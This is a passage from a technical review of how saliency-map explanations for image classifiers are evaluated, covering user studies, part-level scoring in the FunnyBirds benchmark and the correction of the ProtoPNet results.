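One of them is the experiment already mentioned, in which heatmaps helped people only slightly. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 participants whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's predictions: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of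 the examples. Those who saw heatmaps answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.1% for the others (p = 0.045). This is 8.5 right answers out of 14 instead of 7.7, and guessing would give 7.

Participants who saw the maps did learn about some of the image features the network was sensitive to. In the pilot study, most participants preferred LRP, which traces contours, to LIME, which colours in whole superpixels. This is slight evidence against larger units, but superpixels aren't parts, and participants may have preferred accurate outlines.

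In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared the usual pixel-level metrics with the performance of 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one of three methods, Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that keeps only positive gradients, and its maps resemble drawings of edges. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps, then estimated what percentage of the class's images the network would classify correctly and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

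| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of attribution inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Average error of people's accuracy estimates, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |

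Guided Backpropagation did best on four of the seven metrics in the study, including deletion and the share inside the box, but Grad-CAM was the most useful to people. Grad-CAM's advantage in estimating accuracy was significant against both other methods, while its advantage in predicting single photographs was significant only against LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, so a questionnaire about them would not have revealed the difference in usefulness.

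Kares and colleagues then looked within each group for metrics that varied with people's accuracy from class to class. Deletion was related to accuracy in the expected direction for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, as was the share inside the box for Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. With Guided Backpropagation, a share larger by 0.1 was associated with estimates 1.8 points closer to the truth. Other metrics were related to accuracy in the opposite direction from the one expected. With LIME, for example, higher insertion scores were associated with worse estimates.

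Of the seven metrics, only the share inside the box uses a unit people would name, the whole object. Kares and colleagues suggest that this may be why it tracks user performance. This is only a weak hint in favour of part scores. The associations rest on 12 classes, and the statistical model did not account for differences between classes, so a few classes that happened to be easy for both people and the metric could have produced them. Kares and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, by Nguyen and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, in which localisation scores did not indicate how well people could judge predictions using a map. The study also included no part score, so its result for whole objects may not apply to parts.

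Before collecting data for this study, the team registered a prediction that Guided Backpropagation would help users most, because they had read that human perception favours edges over surfaces. They later found the literature on edges and surfaces more divided than they had thought, and replaced the prediction with open questions. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse blobs, then helped people most. The inference from "people see in parts" to "part scores predict understanding" also argues from perception to usefulness.

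The evidence is more favourable on whether people prefer explanations in parts. The Merlin users in *Help Me Help the AI* saw four kinds of mock-up explanation and disagreed most about heatmaps. Ten found the heatmaps too coarse or uninformative, and "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark. Fourteen most liked the explanation that drew boxes around parts of the bird and matched each to a similar part in a reference picture. They said birdwatchers think and teach one another this way. Participants also liked the part-based form of explanations that listed attributes such as "long beak" with a number for each, although some found the numbers confusing or overwhelming.

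These participants were judging mock-ups, and nobody tested whether their favourite helped them predict the app's answers better. The mock-ups also differed in several ways at once, since the heatmaps covered most of the bird and the favourite form added reference pictures along with the parts. A sharper heatmap might have fared better, as participants said they would have liked one that picked out a few distinguishing features.

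*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) reports that people's preferences among explanation methods did not match how well they performed with them. The MorphoSHAP method attributes the prediction to shapes instead of pixels. It finds connected areas that are brighter or darker than some threshold, fills in their holes, repeats this over many thresholds, and estimates a Shapley value for each resulting shape. In the study, 43 participants first saw a photograph with everything hidden except the region that a method rated most important, and chose the object from four classes or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method.

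Participants were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP's shapes and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. Two other region-based methods reached 85.6% and 81.6%. Participants then saw the whole photograph with its label and all four heatmaps, and picked the clearest and most accurate explanation. They chose MorphoSHAP in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%.

This is probably the closest existing comparison of units of explanation, but it does not test parts against pixels. The shapes can be circles, rectangles or irregular blobs, and need not match a nameable part such as a wing. Naming the object is also a different task from predicting what the model will do. People would score perfectly on a region that showed the whole goldfinch, even if the classifier had relied on the thistle.

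Concept-based explanations are closely related to part explanations, but a concept can be a colour, a texture or a caption as well as a part. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment with pictures of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption naming the object. The researchers trained some networks to rely on the caption and others to rely on the picture, then asked 50 people which of the two a network was using. With heatmaps, 52% answered correctly, about the same as guessing. With TCAV, a method that gives one score to each concept a researcher has defined in advance, people were almost always right.

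The difference is very large, but the task favours TCAV. There were only two answers, and a score for a predefined concept nearly gives the right one directly. The heatmap viewers had to work out whether the highlighted region was the caption or the cab. Outside an experiment, nobody knows beforehand that the caption should be among the concepts to test. Still, the result shows that naming the right region can give people information they fail to extract from a map.

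Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, got a less favorable result from a larger study. They generated synthetic images in which they could control each attribute and measure its relevance to the model, then asked 240 participants to identify the relevant attributes. Participants who saw only images and the model's predictions did better than those given concept-based explanations. So explaining a model in semantic units does not guarantee that people will understand it.

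Some of the difficulty may lie in matching regions with meanings. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) describes a "semantic-pixel gap", in which users often struggle to tell which object a highlighted region contains and also have trouble finding a named concept in the image. A part score assumes that the evaluator's mask for "wing" covers what a user would consider the wing, which may not always be true.

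The 2026 study of ConEx measures how well people cross this gap. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, present a method that finds concepts such as "yellow beak" automatically and maps how each contributes to the prediction. In their study, 58 participants looked at a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates for the same class. Each participant worked with three methods:

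| Method | Correct choices | Concepts people could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

Random guessing would give 20%. ConEx did significantly better than ACE and MCD on both measures, so its concepts are apparently easier to recognise and to tell apart. But all three are concept methods, and the study did not include a pixel heatmap, so it cannot show whether people understand a model better through parts than through pixels. Participants also did not have to predict the network's behaviour.

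*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) comes closer to testing prediction. Its participants mark which concepts are present in a photograph, see scores for four classes based on their marks, and select the class they think the model predicts. The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation's highest-scoring class matched the model's prediction. This is reasonable for studying how complicated an explanation can be before people lose track, but it excludes every case in which an easily understood explanation is wrong about what the model predicts.

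None of these studies holds the attributions fixed and changes only the unit. An experimenter could do so by showing one group a set of pixel heatmaps and another group the same values summed over named parts, then asking both groups to predict the model's answers to new photographs. This would test only the display. To test the scores, the experimenter would have to repeat the study with enough explanation methods to see whether those with better part scores also help people predict more accurately. Until someone does this, the premise remains a plausible conjecture. The present evidence against pixel metrics isn't evidence for part metrics, because part scores might be just as poor a guide to how well people predict the model's answers.

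### Can a network's reasons be stated in parts?

Even if people understand images in terms of parts, the network may not process them that way. Single deletion, the score that removes one part at a time, assumes a simplified model that processes each part individually. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this generally need not hold for the real network, but they defend the simplification by arguing that the true causal structure is too complex for anyone to comprehend. It is still unclear how much distortion the simplification introduces.

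One way to find out is to look for part detectors inside the network. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, did this for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Its filters are small pattern detectors that respond more or less strongly at each position in an image. They compared the positions of strong responses with hand-drawn boxes around 105 kinds of object part, such as a horse's head or a car's wheel. They helped the filters considerably by training a correction that moved and resized each detection to fit the part, and by searching for the combination of filters that detected each part best.

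Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts had a usable detector. These were mostly large parts, or parts that distinguish one class from another, such as torsos, heads and wheels. The team then asked people to look at the images that activated each filter most strongly and say whether the highlighted regions had anything in common. Most filters responded to nothing people could identify. On average, about 7% responded to a part of a given object class, and another 10% to something else people could name, such as a colour, a piece of a part or a group of parts.

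The filters that matter for the decision correspond to parts more often. For each class, about nine filters accounted for most of the classifier's ability to recognise it, and 40% of these corresponded to a nameable part. This figure is the most relevant to explanations, which are about what drives the prediction. Still, more than half of the important filters did not correspond to a nameable part.

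These numbers describe one old network. The same study found that parts emerged more clearly in deeper layers and in VGG16, a deeper network, but less clearly in a network trained to recognise scenes. The results also can't rule out that a network represents a part by a pattern of activity across many filters. The search over combinations allowed for this only in a limited way, by pooling the detections of several filters.

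Texture is the better-known problem. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) used images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people chose one of the two classes, they went by shape in about 96% of cases. ResNet-50 did so in about 22% and otherwise went by texture. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes networks that only add up evidence from small patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs.

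The bias depends on the network and its training. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported that a very large model classified images by shape in 87% of cases on the same kind of test, close to the human figure. But a network that classifies by shape could be using the outline of the whole animal rather than its parts.

A part explanation can be accurate and still mislead when the network relies on texture. Suppose a classifier recognises goldfinches by the fine pattern of their feathers, wherever it appears. If the wing makes up half of the visible plumage, it will receive about half of the attribution, and covering it will probably lower the logit more than covering any other part. A part score would then correctly reward the heatmap for ranking the wing first. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the classifier has learned what a goldfinch's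 wing looks like, because the same feathers on any other part would have served equally well. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for MorphoSHAP, which may work less well when a prediction depends on fine texture rather than well-defined shapes.

Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the network and the task, so an evaluator has to check it in each case, for example by moving texture between parts or by testing whether two parts have a joint effect that neither has alone.

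### Why a husky, or why a dog?

The level of detail also depends on what the user wants to know. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that a heatmap is ambiguous without a stated question. They classify questions by granularity ("why a husky?" or "why a dog?") and by reference frame. The answer to "why a husky?" includes all the evidence in favour, while the answer to "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" includes only what separates the two. A map that highlights fur texture could be a good answer to the last question but a poor answer to "why a dog and not a cat?".

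They propose four scores for questions that ordinary deletion does not cover. All four blacken the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measure the area under the resulting curve. The scores differ in which probabilities they follow. For "why a dog?", the score follows the average fall across all classes in the group:

$$\mathrm{PGS} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\alpha}\left[\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G}\big(f_k(x) - f_k(x_\alpha)\big)\right]$$

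Here $G$ is the group of dog classes, $f_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $x_\alpha$ is the photograph $x$ with the top fraction $\alpha$ of its pixels blackened. Suppose the group has five breeds, with probabilities of 0.60 for husky, 0.20 for malamute and 0.05 for each of the other three. Blackening the husky's facial markings changes the first two to 0.20 and 0.55 and leaves the other three unchanged. The husky probability falls by 0.40, so ordinary deletion would count the markings as important. The average over the group falls by only 0.01, because the total probability of the dog classes only drops from 0.95 to 0.90. Both results are correct, but the first measures how much the markings matter for classifying the photograph as a husky, and the second how much they matter for classifying it as a dog.

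The other three scores cover contrasts between two classes, between a class and the rest of its group, and between two groups. Elisha and colleagues computed all four scores for ten explanation methods on four networks and three datasets, adapting the methods where necessary so that each map addressed the question being scored. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best method scored 46.2 on "why this group?" and 5.4 on "why this class and not the rest of its group?". They conclude that groups are easier to explain than fine distinctions. This may well be true, but the four formulas average over different sets of classes, so their scores are hard to compare.

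More tellingly, the five methods ranked in the same order for that network on all four scores: Iterated Integrated Attributions (an earlier method from some of the same researchers), Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. In this experiment, the question changed which pixels a good map should highlight, but the same method remained best at finding them. Calculating these scores also still involves removing pixels, so they show that an evaluation can take account of the user's question without using parts.

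Part-level evaluation has the same problem, because a list of parts also fixes a level of detail. Tversky and Hemenway's results suggest that whole parts suit "why a bird?" better than "why a goldfinch?". The Merlin users wanted finer divisions, and one listed underbelly, chest, rump, wingbars and cap among the terms birdwatchers use. Another remarked that very few species differ in their feet, which are one of the five parts in Hesse and colleagues' dataset. For "why a goldfinch and not a canary?", a list with a single entry for the head would give a heatmap on the black cap the same score as one on the cheek.

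## Turning a heatmap into a score for each part

A heatmap gives one number per pixel, so to get one number per part, an evaluator has to list the parts, mark the pixels that belong to each part, and combine the attributions on those pixels. Each of these steps can change which part is ranked most important.

### Choosing the parts

Birdwatchers name features as fine as wingbars, so a list of parts needs a rule for how finely to divide the bird. For FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues made the parts as fine as possible, provided that each could be named with a single existing word and was attached to the bird's body. The first condition prevents very fine divisions, and the second keeps the altered images realistic. Claws, for example, fail the second condition because they grow from the foot, so removing the foot would leave them floating in the air. The rule produced five parts: beak, wings,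 feet, eyes and tail.

Both wings count as one part here, as do both eyes and both feet. CUB-200-2011, the collection of bird photographs that inspired the dataset, has 15 parts because it separates left from right and adds regions such as crown, nape and throat. Having fewer parts also makes the scores coarser. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.9 with five parts, but only to 0.996 with 15. An evaluator with a short list therefore needs many images before a small difference between two methods is meaningful.

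Overlapping parts cause double counting. If a list contains both "head" and "beak", the attribution on the beak goes into both totals, and the shares of all the parts can add up to more than 100%. The simplest solution is to use parts that don't contain each other. Where overlap is unavoidable, the evaluator can count each pixel only once. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) describes an explanation method that ranks regions of an image. The method divides the image six times with different settings, so the regions overlap heavily. One version scores each new region only on the pixels that previously chosen regions don't cover.

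Hesse and colleagues never remove the body and leave it off their list of parts, which is reasonable for their birds because every species has the same neutral body. They also checked that nothing else in the image reveals the species by removing all five parts, after which classification was no better than random guessing. But a real goldfinch has a bright yellow body, so the same list would omit some of the most obvious evidence. An evaluator working with photographs should probably report the attribution on the body even if it can't be removed realistically.

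The background needs its own row for a similar reason. The part scores leave out attribution on the thistle, which isn't part of the bird, and a background row shows how much of the heatmap they omit.

### Part importance and the important set

Hesse and colleagues convert each explanation with two "interface functions". Part importance, or PI, gives every part a number, usually the sum of the attributions over the part's pixels. The important set, or P, lists the parts whose importance reaches at least $t$% of the heatmap's total. If $A_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $M_j$ is the mask of part $j$, that is, the set of its pixels, then

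$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \sum_{i \in M_j} A_i, \qquad P_t = \Big\{\, j : \mathrm{PI}_j \ge \frac{t}{100} \sum_i A_i \Big\}$$

The last sum covers the whole image, including the body and the background. The single deletion score (SD) compares the order of the parts with the order of their effects on the logit, so it uses PI. The completeness checks, which test whether an explanation finds all the parts that matter, use P.

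The following invented heatmap of a goldfinch has a total attribution of 100:

| Region | Area in pixels | Sum of attribution | Mean per pixel | Rank by sum | Rank by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 40 | 24 | 0.600 | 2 | 1 |
| Eyes | 20 | 6 | 0.300 | 5 | 2 |
| Feet | 60 | 10 | 0.167 | 4 | 3 |
| Tail | 200 | 20 | 0.100 | 3 | 4 |
| Wings | 300 | 27 | 0.090 | 1 | 5 |
| Elsewhere | – | 13 | – | – | – |

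At $t$ = 15%, the important set contains the wings, beak and tail. At $t$ = 5%, it contains all five parts. At exactly 10%, whether it contains the feet depends on which definition in the FunnyBirds paper is used. The main text requires at least $t$% of the total, which includes the feet, while the appendix requires more than $t$%, which excludes them.

### Sum or mean

The two rank columns differ widely, even though both use the same heatmap and masks. The wings rank first by sum and last by mean, and the rank correlation between the two orders is −0.4.

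For single deletion, the sum of a part's pixel attributions is the better score. The evaluator removes all 300 pixels of the wings at once, so the resulting drop in the logit should be compared with their total attribution. With Integrated Gradients, this total is also the wings' share of the difference in output between the photograph and the baseline.

The mean measures attribution per unit of area, which is useful for finding small regions that a viewer should look at first. XRAI ranks regions this way. In one photograph of two goldfinches, it had picked out one bird when the selected regions covered 3% of the image, and both birds at 10%. Ranking by the sum instead could put a large, faintly highlighted stretch of background ahead of a small, strongly highlighted bird.

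*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) measures how far a classifier relies on an object's surroundings with an outside-inside ratio, which is the mean relevance per pixel outside the object's box divided by the mean inside it. If the box covers a tenth of the photograph and receives half of the relevance, the object and its surroundings are equally important by sum, but the ratio of means is 0.11 because the other half of the relevance is spread over nine times as many pixels. Hinns and Martens' tables for zebras and horses also use means, so their ranking of regions cannot be compared directly with one based on sums.

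The mean is sensitive to annotation errors in very small parts. If an annotator marks ten extra pixels as part of the goldfinch's eyes and those pixels have no attribution, the mean for the eyes falls from 0.30 to 0.20, while the sum stays at 6.

Neither version protects against extreme values. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) evaluated heatmaps on 11,849 ImageNet photographs with boxes around the objects. It considered using the share of the total attribution that fell inside the box, but found that a few pixels with extreme scores could dominate it. By that measure, plain gradient maps came out best on ResNet-50. The paper instead used the fraction of the $n$ highest-ranked pixels in the image that lie inside the box, where $n$ is the number of pixels in the box. An evaluator could do the same for parts, for example by counting how many of the 40 highest-ranked pixels lie on the beak. The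 count ignores how large the attributions are, so it can't replace PI, but it can show whether a part's rank depends on one or two pixels.

### What a blank heatmap scores

A uniform heatmap gives every pixel the same value $c$, so it contains no information about the classifier. The sum over a part is $c$ times the part's area, so summing still ranks the goldfinch's parts from largest to smallest, in the order wings, tail, feet, beak and eyes.

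This order can score well by accident. Suppose that removing the beak lowers the logit by 3.0, the wings by 2.0, the tail by 1.0, the feet by 0.5 and the eyes by 0.2. SD rescales the rank correlation so that −1 becomes 0 and 1 stays 1:

| Source of the part ranking | Rank correlation with the logit drops | SD for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Example heatmap, sums | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Uniform heatmap, sums (area only) | 0.4 | 0.70 |
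| Example heatmap, means | 0.0 | 0.50 |

A random ranking of parts has an average SD of 0.5. Ranking parts by area scores above 0.5 whenever larger parts tend to matter more to the classifier, even though it uses no knowledge of the model. On such a dataset, a method with an SD of 0.65 would look better than chance but could still score lower than a blank heatmap, which ranks parts by area. If smaller parts tend to matter more, ranking by area scores below 0.5 and is easier to beat.

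For this reason, every part-level evaluation based on sums should include an area-only baseline. This takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator already has the masks and the logit drops. Hesse and colleagues' table of 24 combinations of network and explanation method has no such row, so it is unclear how much part size could account for each SD score. The pointing game has a similar problem. According to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, a baseline that always points to the centre of the photograph does well, because photographers tend to put the object there.

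Preprocessing can also make the scores depend on a part's area. Software often rescales a heatmap to run from 0 to 1 for display. If the lowest value was negative, this adds a constant to every pixel, which gives large parts more extra attribution than small ones. Adding 0.1 to every pixel of the example raises the beak's score from 24 to 28 and the tail's from 20 to 40, so the tail now scores higher. Multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change the parts' ranking. Evaluators should therefore sum the original attributions, not the values in the displayed image.

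### Negative attributions

Many methods give negative values to pixels that count against the class. The beak's total of 24 could come from positive values alone, from 30 minus 6, or from 100 minus 76. Summing the absolute values instead would give 24, 36 and 176.

It is often desirable to let positive and negative pixel values cancel within a part. Kapishnikov and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for the class "cat" on a photograph of a cat and a dog. Both animals had positive and negative pixels, but the sum was positive inside the cat's box and negative inside the dog's. Summing absolute values would have given the dog a positive score too, as if it were evidence for "cat".

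Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested why single pixels can be unreliable. They generated many random functions of just two pixels, each with an output of 1 when both pixels had the value 127 and no more than 0.5 at any other point on a grid. Changing either pixel would sharply lower the output, so both were equally important. Integrated Gradients still sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero, because its path from the baseline runs through areas of the function far from the input. They observed that attributions over larger regions are more reliable. The two-pixel test doesn't show how large a region has to be, and a goldfinch's eyes may be too small to benefit much.

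Hesse and colleagues scored Integrated Gradients both with its signs and with absolute values, which allows a direct comparison:

| Network | SD, signed | SD, absolute | Completeness, signed | Completeness, absolute | Contrastivity, signed | Contrastivity, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
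| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

Contrastivity tests whether heatmaps for two different classes highlight the parts that belong to each. It fell on all three networks when absolute values replaced signed ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that negative values help identify regions that do not belong to the class, and note that their result contradicts earlier pixel-level tests, where absolute values had helped. SD changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others, so an evaluator who only wants the order of the parts has less reason to keep the signs than one who compares classes.

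A part's sum can also be near zero either because the classifier ignored the part or because strong evidence for and against the class cancelled out. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) describes one way to tell these apart, the Positive Percentage, which divides the positive attribution in a region by the total of the absolute values there. The beak with 30 positive and 6 negative units scores 30 / 36 = 0.83, while the beak with 100 positive and 76 negative units scores 100 / 176 = 0.57, although both have the same part importance.

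### Widening the mask

Gradient-based heatmaps often highlight edges, and a mask that follows a part's outline exactly may miss half of its edge. Hesse and colleagues widen every mask with a 5 by 5 square, which adds two pixels on each side. Kapishnikov and colleagues widen the regions in XRAI by five pixels. They explain that their regions' borders usually run along image edges, and that attributions on the two sides of a thin edge are often related.

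Widening the masks enlarges small parts proportionally much more than large ones. If the goldfinch's eyes were a single rectangle of 4 by 5 pixels, two extra pixels on each side would increase their area from 20 to 72 pixels, or 3.6 times. A 15 by 20 rectangle for the wings would grow from 300 to 456 pixels, only about 1.5 times. The added pixels may also belong to the background or to a neighbouring part, such as the face next to the beak. An area-only baseline should use the widened masks because the evaluator sums over those.

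Widening by any reasonable amount doesn't help when the heatmap is much coarser than the parts. One cell of a Grad-CAM map for VGG covers 256 pixels, more than the beak, eyes, feet or tail in the example. If a single cell covered both the beak and the eyes with roughly one value, the beak would get about twice the importance of the eyes just because it is twice as large. Within a cell, Grad-CAM therefore behaves much like the area-only baseline. Hesse and colleagues found that coarse methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE tend to miss important parts, and they suspect this is because the methods localise poorly and their parts are small.

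### Choosing the threshold

Whether a part is in the important set depends on $t$ and on the attribution in the rest of the heatmap. If the attribution elsewhere in the goldfinch photograph were 113 instead of 13, the total would be 200 and a part would need 30 units to pass at 15%. No part would pass, even though the attribution on the bird was unchanged. SD would stay the same because the order of the parts would not change. Heatmaps that put a lot of attribution outside the parts therefore do worse on scores that use P than on scores that use PI.

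Negative attributions can have the opposite effect. With −62 elsewhere, the total would be 25, the cut-off at 15% would be 3.75, and all five parts would pass. If the total is zero or negative, a percentage of it is not a meaningful cut-off. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing by the sum of the positive values, but this changes the definition of P and should be reported.

A low $t$ marks nearly every part as important, which raises scores on the completeness checks. To counter this, Hesse and colleagues add a score called distractibility, which is lower when the important set includes parts or background objects that the model does not need. They choose the $t$ that best balances completeness and distractibility. For one set of illustrations, they use $t$ = 0.02, presumably 2% of the total. At that value, the goldfinch example would again include all five parts.

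Choosing $t$ this way is sensible, but it uses the same scores that the evaluator then reports. If each method gets its own $t$, each appears at its best, and a user who applies one cut-off to all heatmaps may see worse results. Publishing the scores at several values of $t$ would let readers judge how much the ranking of methods depends on $t$.

### Explanations that are not heatmaps

Hesse and colleagues wanted to compare heatmaps with other kinds of explanation, so they defined PI and P separately for each kind. They treat LIME's output as a binary map, in which each pixel is either important or not. A part belongs to P if $t$% of its pixels are important, and PI is undefined.

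LIME has an SD and a contrastivity of 0 in the results table. These zeros lower its overall average to about 0.3, although its completeness ranges from 0.86 to 0.91. The zeros result from the conversion and don't show that LIME ranked the parts wrongly. An evaluator who kept LIME's superpixel weights could have summed them over the parts like any other attributions.

ProtoPNet led to a longer dispute. This network classifies a bird by comparing patches of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches from its training images. For each prototype, it produces a similarity map of how closely each area of the photograph resembles the prototype. The usual display is a box around the area of highest similarity.

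To convert the boxes into part scores, Hesse and colleagues filled each box with a single value, the prototype's similarity score multiplied by its weight for the class, and set everything outside the box to zero. They then added up the boxes for all of the class's prototypes and summed the result over each part. For P, they counted a part as important if $t$% of its pixels lay inside the boxes. ProtoPNet's SD was 0.24, and they concluded that its explanations were poor at showing which parts mattered more.

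An SD of 0.24 should have looked odd. It corresponds to an average rank correlation of −0.52, so the explanations would have had to rank the parts largely backwards. Vague explanations should score close to 0.5.

Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, objected to the boxes. In one of their examples, a box covers almost the whole bird, so the eyes receive an importance of 333.04 when the similarity map gives them 0. They proposed multiplying each similarity map by its prototype's weight for the class, adding up the maps and treating the result like any other heatmap. They began with their own reimplementation, because the original code was not yet public. When Hesse and colleagues released the code, Opłatek and colleagues found a serious error in it. Their errata gives the scores before and after the correction,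 and replaces the earlier results in the body of their paper:

| Score | Original code, boxes | Corrected code, boxes | Corrected code, similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Contrastivity | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Completeness: important set covers enough parts to identify the species | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Completeness: keeping only the important set preserves the prediction | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
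| Completeness: removing the important set changes the prediction | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Distractibility (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Correcting the code raised SD by 0.51, and switching to similarity maps added 0.08. Even with boxes, the corrected code gives ProtoPNet an SD of 0.75, higher than any heatmap method that Hesse and colleagues applied to an ordinary ResNet-50, the best of which reached 0.59. The original conclusion about how well ProtoPNet ranks parts therefore no longer holds. Their criticism of its contrastivity is better supported, since Integrated Gradients reached 0.98 on ResNet-50.

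Scores on the three completeness checks fell with the similarity maps, which Opłatek and colleagues consider a sign of greater precision. Large boxes mark too many parts as important, and marking nearly every part is bound to include those that matter. Hesse and colleagues had similarly found that 18.5% of the individual patches ProtoPNet matched to prototypes contained four or five of the bird's five parts. Once distractibility is included, the overall completeness score barely changes, from about 0.75 to 0.74.

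However, the comparison not only replaces the boxes with more precise similarity maps but also changes the rule for including a part in P. With boxes, a part is included if enough of its area lies inside them. With similarity maps, it is included if it has a large enough share of the total attribution. A small part can pass the area test because a box may cover it entirely, yet fail the attribution test. The errata does not separate the effects of these two changes.

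Opłatek and colleagues recommend similarity maps because they resemble the heatmaps that other methods produce, which is a good reason when comparing ProtoPNet with Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients. But similarity maps are also approximate, because software enlarges them from a coarse grid and each grid cell can depend on a much wider area of the photograph than it appears to cover. ProtoPNet's users normally see boxes, so an evaluator who wants to know whether those users get a correct impression of which parts mattered should score the boxes, using the corrected code.

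Hesse and colleagues warned that there may be no single correct way to define PI and P, and that readers should be cautious when comparing different kinds of explanation. Comparisons between papers need the same caution. Myana and colleagues report that their 2026 method beats the next-best one by an average of 3.4% on FunnyBirds completeness. Changing the conversion for ProtoPNet lowered its scores on three completeness checks by 4 to 8%, even though the network and its prototypes stayed the same. A 3.4% lead can be meaningful among heatmaps that all went through the same conversion, but not against a score from another paper that used different masks, signs or thresholds.

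## Removing whole parts from synthetic birds

To judge the importance an explanation assigns to each part, an evaluator needs something to compare it with, such as the drop in the logit when that part is missing. That drop is hard to measure in a photograph because cutting out a goldfinch's beak leaves a hole or a smear. For FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues drew the birds with 3D software. To remove a beak, they render the same scene again without it, which reveals whatever was behind it.

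### Fifty invented species

FunnyBirds contains 50 species, 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings by hand, varying their shape, colour or both. Each species combines one choice from each group, which gives 2,592 possible species, and they drew the 50 at random. The software attaches the parts to a neutral body that all species share, then adds random background objects, lighting and viewpoint to produce cartoon-like images.

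Every complete bird has all five parts. If some species had no feet, removing the feet from another bird could turn it into a correct picture of that species, and the classifier would be right to change its answer.

### Training on incomplete birds

To prevent domain shift, Hesse and colleagues trained every network on both complete and incomplete birds. They removed between zero and five random parts from each image in half of the training set. If each number of removed parts is equally likely, about 42% of all training images lack at least one part. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) gives the share as 41%.

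A bird with parts missing may fit several species, and one with no parts left fits all 50, so the label must include every species that fits. For example, species 10 and 24 differ only in their wings, so a bird of either species without wings fits both. Its label marks the two as equally correct, and the network learns to divide its confidence between them.

Such ambiguity is common when several parts are missing. According to Ngo and colleagues, the visible parts match only one species in 30% of incomplete images, compared with 97% of complete ones. In the other 3% of complete images, the viewpoint presumably hides a part.

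Removing one part from a complete bird seldom makes its species ambiguous. Among 50 species drawn at random from 2,592, only about ten pairs should differ in a single part. In roughly nine cases out of ten, the other four parts therefore still identify the species, and a perfect classifier could keep its answer with full confidence. How far the logit falls depends on how much the particular network relies on the removed part, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

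Five parts can be present or absent in 32 combinations, all of which can occur in training. The evaluation therefore never shows the network a kind of image it has not learned to handle. Because the training removals are random, the same network can be used to test every explanation method, unlike with ROAR. However, the scores apply only to networks trained this way, so an existing bird classifier must be retrained before its heatmaps can be tested on FunnyBirds.

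### Completeness: does the explanation include the parts that matter?

The evaluation first measures the network's accuracy and its background independence, which is the share of background objects whose removal lowers the logit by less than 5%. If a network responded to everything in the image, an evenly coloured heatmap would be correct and easily get a good score. Nearly all of the networks scored 0.99 or 1 on background independence.

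The completeness protocols then use the important set P, which contains the parts that pass the threshold described in the previous section. For the goldfinch heatmap with a threshold of 15%, these are the wings, beak and tail.

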